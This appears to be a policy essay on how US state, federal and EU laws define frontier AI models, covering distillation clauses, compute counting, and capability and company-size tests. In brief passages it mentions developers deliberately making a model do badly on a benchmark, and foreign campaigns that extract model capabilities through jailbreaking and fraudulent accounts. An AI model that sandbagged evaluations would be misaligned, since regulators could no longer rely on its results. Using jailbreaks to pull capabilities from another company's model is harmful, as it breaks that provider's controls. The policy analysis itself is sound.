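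In the March version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the $5 million minimum was still part of the definition of a "large developer", the only kind of company with duties once it had trained a model. A large developer had to have trained a frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. Every model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model, however little it cost. One reader of Mowshowitz's post misread the bill, fearing that without a minimum for distilled models it could catch a hedge fund with $100 million of specialised models because an intern had distilled a Meta model for a few hundred dollars. But both sums had to be spent on frontier models. Moving the minimum mainly helped companies that were already large developers, by exempting their cheap distilled models.

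Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, makes a similar objection to the later text, describing a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for catastrophes. Under the June text, a model that cost just over $5 million would have been a frontier model, but the startup would not have been a large developer until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models.

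### Why New York dropped it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives 27 March 2026 as the date she signed the amendments. The New York State Senate's amending text repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that does not mention distillation. The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would have been about 19 March, so its distillation clause may have been in force for about a week.

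The main argument for the amendments was consistency with California, whose law has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this could make compliance easier for companies working in several states. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The RAISE Act*, Bores recalls an earlier bill of his that copied a California rule on who owns employees' inventions. He says technology companies supported it because it meant no additional work for them.

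Some opponents had objected to having the clause at all. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, complained in a letter to legislative leaders about obligations that apply to companies "because they build AI derived from frontier models". It feared that leading developers would restrict their open releases and startups would lose access to them. But the Alliance also argued in the letter that computation is a bad measure of risk because efficient smaller models already compete with the largest ones, and that point is also the best argument for keeping a distillation clause.

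Mowshowitz thought the burden would be tiny. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distilled models had cost over $5 million, and it answered probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that about six companies would pass that mark by 2029, in addition to six that train frontier models from scratch. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but the $100 million spending test supports the same conclusion. If few companies had to comply, dropping the clause also did little to reduce the burden on companies.

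### Problems with naming a technique

New York's definition soon differed from ordinary usage. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) used "distillation" to mean prompting one model to produce training data for another. The think tank CNAS (2026) defined it similarly in June. Neither definition requires the second model to be smaller than the first or to have similar abilities. A company that trained a model on answers from a rival's model of equal size would therefore be distilling under both of these definitions, but not under New York's.

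If the teacher only scored the student's attempts, a developer could also relabel the process as reinforcement learning, which is not a "supervised learning technique". Kickstarting and reincarnation might have fallen outside the definition for the same reason. The Act did not specify whether "larger" referred to the total number of weights or, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number used for each token. The teacher also had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a student taught only by another student was not covered.

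Read literally, the clause could also have applied to ordinary training. Web pages now contain a great deal of text written by chatbots, and a developer who trains on them uses "the output of a larger artificial intelligence model". The Act set no minimum share of such text in the training data. Even deliberate use can be hard to trace. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, then uses that program to produce far more data. It is unclear whether a model trained on that later data is a student of GPT.

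The Act contained some protection against this. "Applying" distillation to a frontier model suggests a deliberate act, so a court would probably not have counted stray chatbot text. The student also had to have abilities similar to its teacher's, which excludes most small models. But that condition would have become easier to meet as methods improved. A cheap model trained in 2028 could match a frontier model from 2025 whose text happened to be in its data. A developer also could not know for sure whether its model met the condition until after training, although the June text required a safety protocol only before release.

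The $5 million minimum excluded far more. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a student with 70 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens. The Olmo team's four fine-tuning runs cost about $74,000 in total. The Act counted only the "final training run", so it left out the cost of running the teacher. If a company spent $20 million on pre-training a student and then $1 million on training it on the teacher's answers, the compute cost could have been $21 million or $1 million, depending on what "final training run" meant.

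The table applies the three definitions to four invented models, assuming a cost of $7 million per 10^25 operations. The first student's teacher used 2 × 10^26 operations, and the two students that cost $7 million each match their teachers.

| Model | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 9 × 10^25, fine-tuned by the same company with 6 × 10^25 | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered |
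| Student trained with 10^25 ($7 million) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, counting only its own training |
| Similar student trained with 10^24 ($700,000) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Student trained with 10^25, taught only by the $7 million student | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The $700,000 student model is the hardest case for those who want the statute to name distillation. They argue that a model can have abilities its developer did not pay for, but a cost minimum exempts the developers who paid least. Without a minimum, the clause would apply to many cheap models, and regulators would have to decide whether each one's abilities were similar enough to its teacher's.

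Federal policy has since concentrated on how companies obtain a teacher's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House was treating large-scale distillation as theft when it involved fraudulent accounts, evasion of access controls or breaches of an American company's terms. This approach avoids having to classify the student, but it does not require anyone to test the student for dangerous abilities, and it does not apply to a company that distils its own unreleased teacher.

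## The case for defining by capability or by company

The $700,000 student model falls outside all three definitions in the last table because they depend on how a developer made the model and what that cost. A legislature could instead cover any model with certain abilities, which would include the student if it is as dangerous as its teacher. Or it could cover any company above a certain size and apply the law to everything that company builds.

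### Defining a model by what it can do

In its August 2026 commentary, the Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, write the definition. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on the capabilities that create the risks, and update it regularly. The commentary argues that training methods keep improving, so developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Two models with the same abilities can therefore face different rules. In a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker similarly argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes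 quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

American policy began with a definition of this kind. Executive Order 14110 regulated "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats this term as related to, but not synonymous with, the more common "frontier models". A dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of weights and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was to apply to its reporting duties only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The three states later adopted that threshold and left out the capability test.

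The EU AI Act still relies mainly on capability to decide which models pose systemic risk. A model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation favours this approach because the standard rises as the state of the art advances.

With a moving reference point, however, a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may not be in 2027, even though it can still do everything it could before. If its abilities were dangerous enough to regulate in 2025, they still are unless defences have improved. A relative definition works well for a law meant to investigate new risks, but less well for one meant to contain known risks.

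The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 instead used a fixed reference point, the expected performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A model would not have dropped out of this class when its rivals improved, but the class would have grown every year as more developers reached the 2024 level. The reference model also did not exist. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. A developer applying the test would have had to estimate how well a 2024 model trained with that much compute would have performed, and then whether its own model would do as well.

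### Entering and leaving the European class

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption presents its arguments when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can therefore designate a model partly because it is popular. The provider must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission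 to reconsider.

Designation could cover the $700,000 student model, which no other rule described so far does. But someone would first have to notice the model and show the Commission what it can do, and a small developer has no duty to notify anyone.

The Act's drafters meant the rebuttal for exceptional cases, but it may become routine. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the EU threshold. A provider whose model is just above 10^25 may find it fairly easy to show that the model is not among the most advanced. If many providers did so, the Commission would have to examine each case or raise the threshold.

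### Measuring capability in time

A capability test needs a trained model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. At that point there may be no settled answer to what the model can do. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would not require a company to protect the weights during training.

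Scaling laws used to make this less of a problem. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when most progress came from larger pre-training runs, regulators could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to train it, and prepare for the risks. If progress now depends more on other methods, definitions based on compute and on capability both become less useful, because compute is a worse proxy for capability and capability is harder to forecast before training.

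Capability is also hard to express as a single number. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a reasoning model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. The same model can fail a test with a small computing budget and pass it with a large one. It may do better still with search tools, or with several copies working together. A statute would have to specify the computing budget, the tools, and how hard the tester must try.

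Developers would prefer an undemanding test and, as Heim and Koessler noted, can make a model do badly on a chosen benchmark. Even without manipulation, a benchmark stops separating the leading models from the rest once most new models answer nearly every question correctly, and the regulator then needs a new test and passing mark.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most that a capability definition would discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about these models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a main purpose of regulation is to find out which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, since experts disagree about both. A law with a capability definition cannot do this, because it applies only after somebody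 has settled those questions.

The European arrangement avoids part of this problem. A model enters the class when it passes a compute threshold, and the provider has to produce evidence to get it out, so the provider has a reason to test. The provider still wants a low score, so the Commission cannot simply trust the results. A developer below the threshold has nothing to gain by looking for abilities that could lead to a designation.

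A capability test does badly on two of the criteria for California's yearly review, because it is hard to apply early and hard for outsiders to verify. Compute is easier for outsiders to verify, at least for models far from the threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify.

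It is also unclear whether CAISI could do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agency as sidelined and under-resourced, and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The post also notes that the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main House bills, does not mention CAISI and gives nearly all the responsibilities to a new official. An agency in this position would struggle to rewrite a legal definition regularly while companies contested each version.

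### Defining the class by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define the law's coverage by company. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research is work on models that use extensive, diverse training data, with the aim of matching or surpassing typical human abilities across many tasks. A company that met the spending threshold would have duties covering its training, testing, security and deployment, regardless of how much compute it used for any one model. They offer the text as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could change the threshold, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

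Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which came out around the time of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered it. The bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many frontier models in those subjects. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both.

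They also argue that many risks do not come from a single model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. It might also combine a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons with a much weaker model that has it. A rule about the properties of individual models would miss all of these risks.

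American financial regulation often regulates whole companies because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Regulators can approve each drug separately because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not normally make it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the reasoning behind financial regulation applies to AI. AI developers keep changing their products after release, and the same security team and monitoring software may protect all of a developer's products.

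A company test also avoids some questions about whether a new model inherits coverage from an older one. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a far more efficient design, then trains a new model of that design with too few operations to meet the threshold. Under a compute rule, someone has to decide whether the new model is covered because of how its design was discovered, but the company's status under the Carnegie proposal does not depend on that decision.

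The sample text also has boundary problems. Accountants would have to separate spending on covered research from spending on narrow models, such as those that choose advertisements, and on the chips that serve customers. The phrase about human abilities is also a capability test, although it applies to the developer's aim rather than the finished model. These problems should matter less in practice than those of a compute count. A company that spends $5 billion a year on general models cannot plausibly reclassify four-fifths of it, so only companies fairly close to the spending threshold would have much room to dispute whether they are covered.

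A more recent proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legally binding rules, and make every frontier developer a member. Members could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to the federal courts. The executive branch has been considering such a body. The body's rules would apply to companies, but the statute creating it would still have to define "frontier developer". Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design in which a company comes under the law because of one of its models, but its duties also cover its other activities.

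### Revenue tests, small firms and affiliates

California and New York apply a company-size test only to developers that meet the compute threshold. The strictest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its research into a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. An investor that supplies billions of dollars and most of the chips but does not control the developer is therefore not an affiliate, and its revenue does not count.

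Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, mentions SSI (Safe Superintelligence), a laboratory with a reported value of $32 billion. A laboratory can raise and spend billions of dollars before it has any revenue. In California, such a company would become a frontier developer as soon as it trained a large enough model, but it would not become a large frontier developer until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million. A small firm with a strong distilled model is even harder for a legal definition to cover, because its revenue, spending and training compute are all low.

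For foreign laboratories, the difficulty is mostly getting evidence. California's definition of a developer includes foreign companies, but the state's regulators cannot easily inspect the accounts of a private company in China. If that company publishes its model's weights and reports how many tokens it trained on, anyone can estimate the training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. For open foreign models, compute is therefore easier to check than revenue or research spending.

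### What the House texts define

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, has the same threshold of 10^26 as California but applies a revenue test earlier, in the definition of a frontier developer. A company must have more than $50 million in gross revenue to meet that definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory with no sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer, whatever it trained.

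Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte describes it as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models". The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
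- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Licensed verification organisations would also assess very large developers.

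The spending test is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and is better drafted in one respect. It counts money "paid or incurred", whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, so changing accounting methods does not move a company into another tier. But a developer has to meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and off the bill's public register, which lists only large and very large developers.

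Some of the other definitions have drafting problems. The July text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Contracts and statutes usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is the most common arrangement, although a court would probably try to avoid that result.

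The compute count has a similar defect. It includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" by the developer. Elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights takes no training computation, so that definition does not fit the compute count. Continued pre-training, which is not listed, may or may not count.

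The bill also covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through its first large run has started training something that is not yet a frontier model. California avoids this problem by covering anyone who intends to use that much computation.

The texts also differ on what a model is. SB 53's definition begins with "an engineered or machine-based system". H.R. 9925 borrows its meaning from a 2020 statute that also defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system. The definition in the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), begins with a set of parameters (the weights). This could matter for the product mentioned earlier that switches between two models of 9 × 10^25 operations each. If a model is a set of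 parameters, neither exceeds 10^26, but if a model is a system, a regulator could argue that the product is one model with a total of 1.8 × 10^26.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes this as a power to adjust the thresholds to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but raising a threshold can only release developers from the law. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, yet a compute threshold should arguably fall as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

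The table applies four tests to invented companies whose sales and spending stay the same for three years. The last column uses a compute threshold of 10^25 with no size test.

| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Spending above $1 billion a year | Compute above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales, $1.5 billion a year on AI, model of 3 × 10^26 | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Covered | Covered |
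| Start-up with $20 million in yearly sales, $20 million a year on AI, model of 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software company with $10 billion in yearly sales, $2 billion a year on AI, largest model 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Industrial group with $8 billion in yearly sales, $600 million a year on AI, model of 2 × 10^26 | Large | Large | Not covered | Covered |

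Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind companies like the software company, a large developer whose models are strong for their size. A weakness of their sample text is that it misses the industrial group, which can train a very large model without spending $1 billion in a year. A legislature could cover both by applying the law to any company that meets either test.

### Definitions in the December proposals

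The consequences of being covered differ greatly among the newer bills. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Over-inclusion would do more harm there than under a transparency law, because the developer of a harmless model just above the line would have to wait for permission, whereas in California it would have to publish some documents. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a mistake at the boundary should do less damage.

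The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This would make a capability definition more practical, because the government could use its own test results instead of relying on the developer's. But the government has to choose which companies to put evaluators in before there is a finished model to test, so it needs a criterion it can observe earlier, such as planned compute or company size. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to frontier models and frontier labs without setting a threshold.

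The draft would also allow CAISI to make developers keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A limit on inputs could use the familiar count of operations. To enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI would need an agreed way to measure them, even if Congress defined the covered models by compute.

### Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act.

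The government's power over these models would have been narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

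David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected to how many companies the draft would cover. He wrote on 17 October that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reported the argument that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, giving better-funded laboratories an advantage.

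Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25 floating-point operations. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of that size costs about $7 million, which many venture-funded companies could afford. The EU uses the same threshold, but providers can try to rebut the presumption it triggers.

A size test would answer most of this objection. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company counts as large only after spending $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. If Congress lowered that bill's compute threshold to 10^25 and kept the spending test, a start-up with a $7 million training run would still fall far below the large tier. Congress could limit the main duties to large developers, which is roughly what Sacks's remark about true frontier companies implies. The lower threshold would then cover the software company in the table, and perhaps some of the small reasoning models that Ball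 and Ramakrishnan worry about.

The start-up would be exempt even if its model were as dangerous as a frontier laboratory's. Congress could let the government designate individual models, as the European Commission can. The government would then need a way to find and test such a model before the start-up published the weights.

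## Does a computation count work when one model teaches another?

When one model teaches another, some operations go into training the teacher and others into running it to teach the student. A law that counts operations has to specify whether the student's total includes both sets, only one or neither.

### Three ways to teach a model

In ordinary pre-training, the program compares the student's prediction with the one token that actually came next in the text. In the classic form of distillation, it compares the prediction with the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position as:

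L = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token. The program divides both models' raw scores by τ, the "temperature", before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more influence. These experiments use τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

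Suppose a sentence could end in "mat" or "sofa". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives each 0.5. The loss is then 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student could not have learned these probabilities from the original sentence alone, because it contained only one of the two words.

A developer can read these probabilities from its own models and from models with published weights, but usually not from a rival's chatbot. The second method needs only text. The teacher writes answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and the student trains on that text with the ordinary loss. A developer can reuse the same text to train any number of students.

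In the third method, the student generates the attempts and the teacher scores them, either token by token or as a whole, so the student learns from its own mistakes. The teacher has to run throughout training because the attempts change as the student improves.

Running a model takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, and training it takes about 6. Training a student with 100 billion weights therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, while running a teacher with 400 billion weights takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes or scores. If the teacher writes or scores every token in the student's training data, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student.

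### How much compute distillation saves

The factor of ten that Pistillo and Villalobos put forward comes from work published before 2025. Much of that work measured model size; TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT was 40% smaller. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from explanations written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a student that is ten times smaller than its teacher can also perform worse.

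The MiniLLM experiments are better evidence because they compare models of equal performance. The best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings.

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, did design theirs for nearly that purpose. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets. In another, the team kept the students the same and varied the teachers' size and training. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

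In these experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a large, briefly trained teacher and a small, thoroughly trained one with the same loss produced equally good students. Better teachers produced better students only up to a point. Beyond it, the teacher was too hard for the student to imitate, and the student ended up worse. This is called the capacity gap. Some students did better than their teachers. A teacher's training compute is therefore an unreliable guide to what its student can do, which matters for deciding whether a legal count should include it.

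The team also worked out when distillation is worth the expense. In simplified form, with P_S and P_T for the weights of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T for their training tokens, the full cost is:

C = 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × D_S + 6 × P_T × D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues included the third term, distillation always produced a worse student than ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training did as well or better.

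Distillation may appear to use much less compute if a law counts only the student's training, but it will show no saving if the law adds the teacher's training to the student's total.

These experiments measured loss on web text in models far smaller than those at the frontier. They did not test how much a student gains from a teacher's written reasoning, which is prominent in the 2026 disputes. Results for larger models are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite better results from distillation during pre-training in Google's Gemma and Gemini models, but also a 2024 study in which distillation produced less capable models than ordinary training did.

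### What the European annex counts

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the EU had said anything about teachers. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has since settled most of the question for the threshold of 10^25:

- Providers may leave out the compute that trained a "parent" model used in distillation.
- They should include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples they discarded.
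- They may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. If a teacher with 400 billion weights generated 2 trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Including it brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only 6% over the threshold and well inside the 30% error that the Commission allows.

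The total depends on how the developer uses the teacher, as the table shows. The last row goes beyond the annex by including the teacher's training, also on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the developer does | What the total includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the student and publishes the 2 trillion tokens | Student's training | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Keeps the 2 trillion tokens private | Student's training, writing the data | 1.06 × 10^25 |
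| Keeps them private after discarding another 2 trillion | Student's training, writing all 4 trillion | 1.22 × 10^25 |
| Has the teacher give probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens instead | Student's training, running the teacher | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Keeps the 2 trillion tokens private | Student's training, writing the data, training the teacher | 4.66 × 10^25 |

Discarded samples can add more to the compute total than the samples the developer keeps. The student's own training is 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and the teacher can generate 1.25 trillion tokens with that much compute. A developer who keeps one sample in ten would reach the threshold after obtaining 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training data.

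The fourth row involves some interpretation, because the annex does not mention teachers that only give probabilities for existing text, and such a teacher arguably generates no data. But the annex's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the exemption for teachers covers only their training. A provider should therefore probably count the compute the teacher uses here too. Token-by-token scoring of the student's attempts would count for the same reason.

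The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That reason applies to text a provider finds on the web but not to 2 trillion tokens it has just generated itself, yet the exemption covers both. In the example, the developer could reduce its total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 by publishing its dataset, without changing the model. Rivals could then train on the data without having to count it either. Publishing is therefore unattractive for a company whose data is valuable, but much less so for one that publishes its data anyway.

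Counting private data is also difficult when the teacher belongs to somebody else. The annex does not limit the count to forward passes that the provider ran itself, so answers bought from another company should count. But the buyer usually does not know how many weights the seller's model uses per token. If the buyer in the example guesses 200 billion instead of 400 billion, the total is only about 8% too low, but at 9.8 × 10^24 it puts the model below the threshold.

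If the student starts from some of the teacher's weights, the teacher's training also counts, because the annex requires providers to count the training behind any weights they build on. The teacher's training does not count if the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, even if the student ends up equally capable.

### What California and New York would count

Every total in the table is below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws, but a larger example could exceed it. Training a student with 400 billion weights on 35 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations. If a teacher with a trillion weights generated 10 trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.04 × 10^26. The student is a frontier model only if the operations used to generate the data count.

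The student in the example is probably not a frontier model under California's law, or under New York's, which has the same wording. California's total covers the original training run and the developer's later modifications of the model, and generating data is neither of these. Someone could argue that computing power spent on preparing the training data was still "used" to train the model. But the EU's recital 111 lists synthetic data generation by name, and California's legislators, who wrote their law a year later, did not mention it.

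The teacher's operations may count if it scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, because the statute includes reinforcement learning and the scoring is part of that run. The same number of operations by the same teacher could then count if they took place during the run but not if they took place before it.

Neither California's nor New York's text gives much basis for counting the teacher's training toward the student's total. The count includes computation used for changes a developer makes to a preceding foundation model, but a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is not a changed version of the teacher. New York's legislature removed its distillation clause when it adopted California's wording, which makes it harder to argue that the new definition covers students because of their teachers. New York's regulator could still use its rulemaking power to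 issue a rule on generated data. If one company trained both models and the teacher exceeded 10^26 operations, that company is a frontier developer because of the teacher, but duties tied to a particular frontier model would not apply to the student.

### The disputes over American models

In 2026, the American government began to describe some distillation as theft, after treating it mainly as a way to save compute. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in February of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic had named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI as the source of 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

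On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4. The memorandum describes foreign campaigns that extract capabilities through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to identify and punish the companies responsible.

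The April text of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), uses the term "model extraction attack". It means the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to build or improve another model, where the querying meets any one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
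- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms of use that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train or improve another model.

The definition sets no minimum amount of compute or data and does not require the student to be smaller than its teacher or similar to it. A developer that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission is not carrying out an attack, however much it extracts. Training on an open-weight model is not an attack either, because the definition applies only to closed models. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, or from the use of several accounts together.

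The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics of the bill object that it relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can change at any time. They would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The April text supports their objection, because any one of the three conditions is enough. A researcher who used a genuine account but broke a clause against training on the outputs could count as carrying out an attack without committing any fraud.

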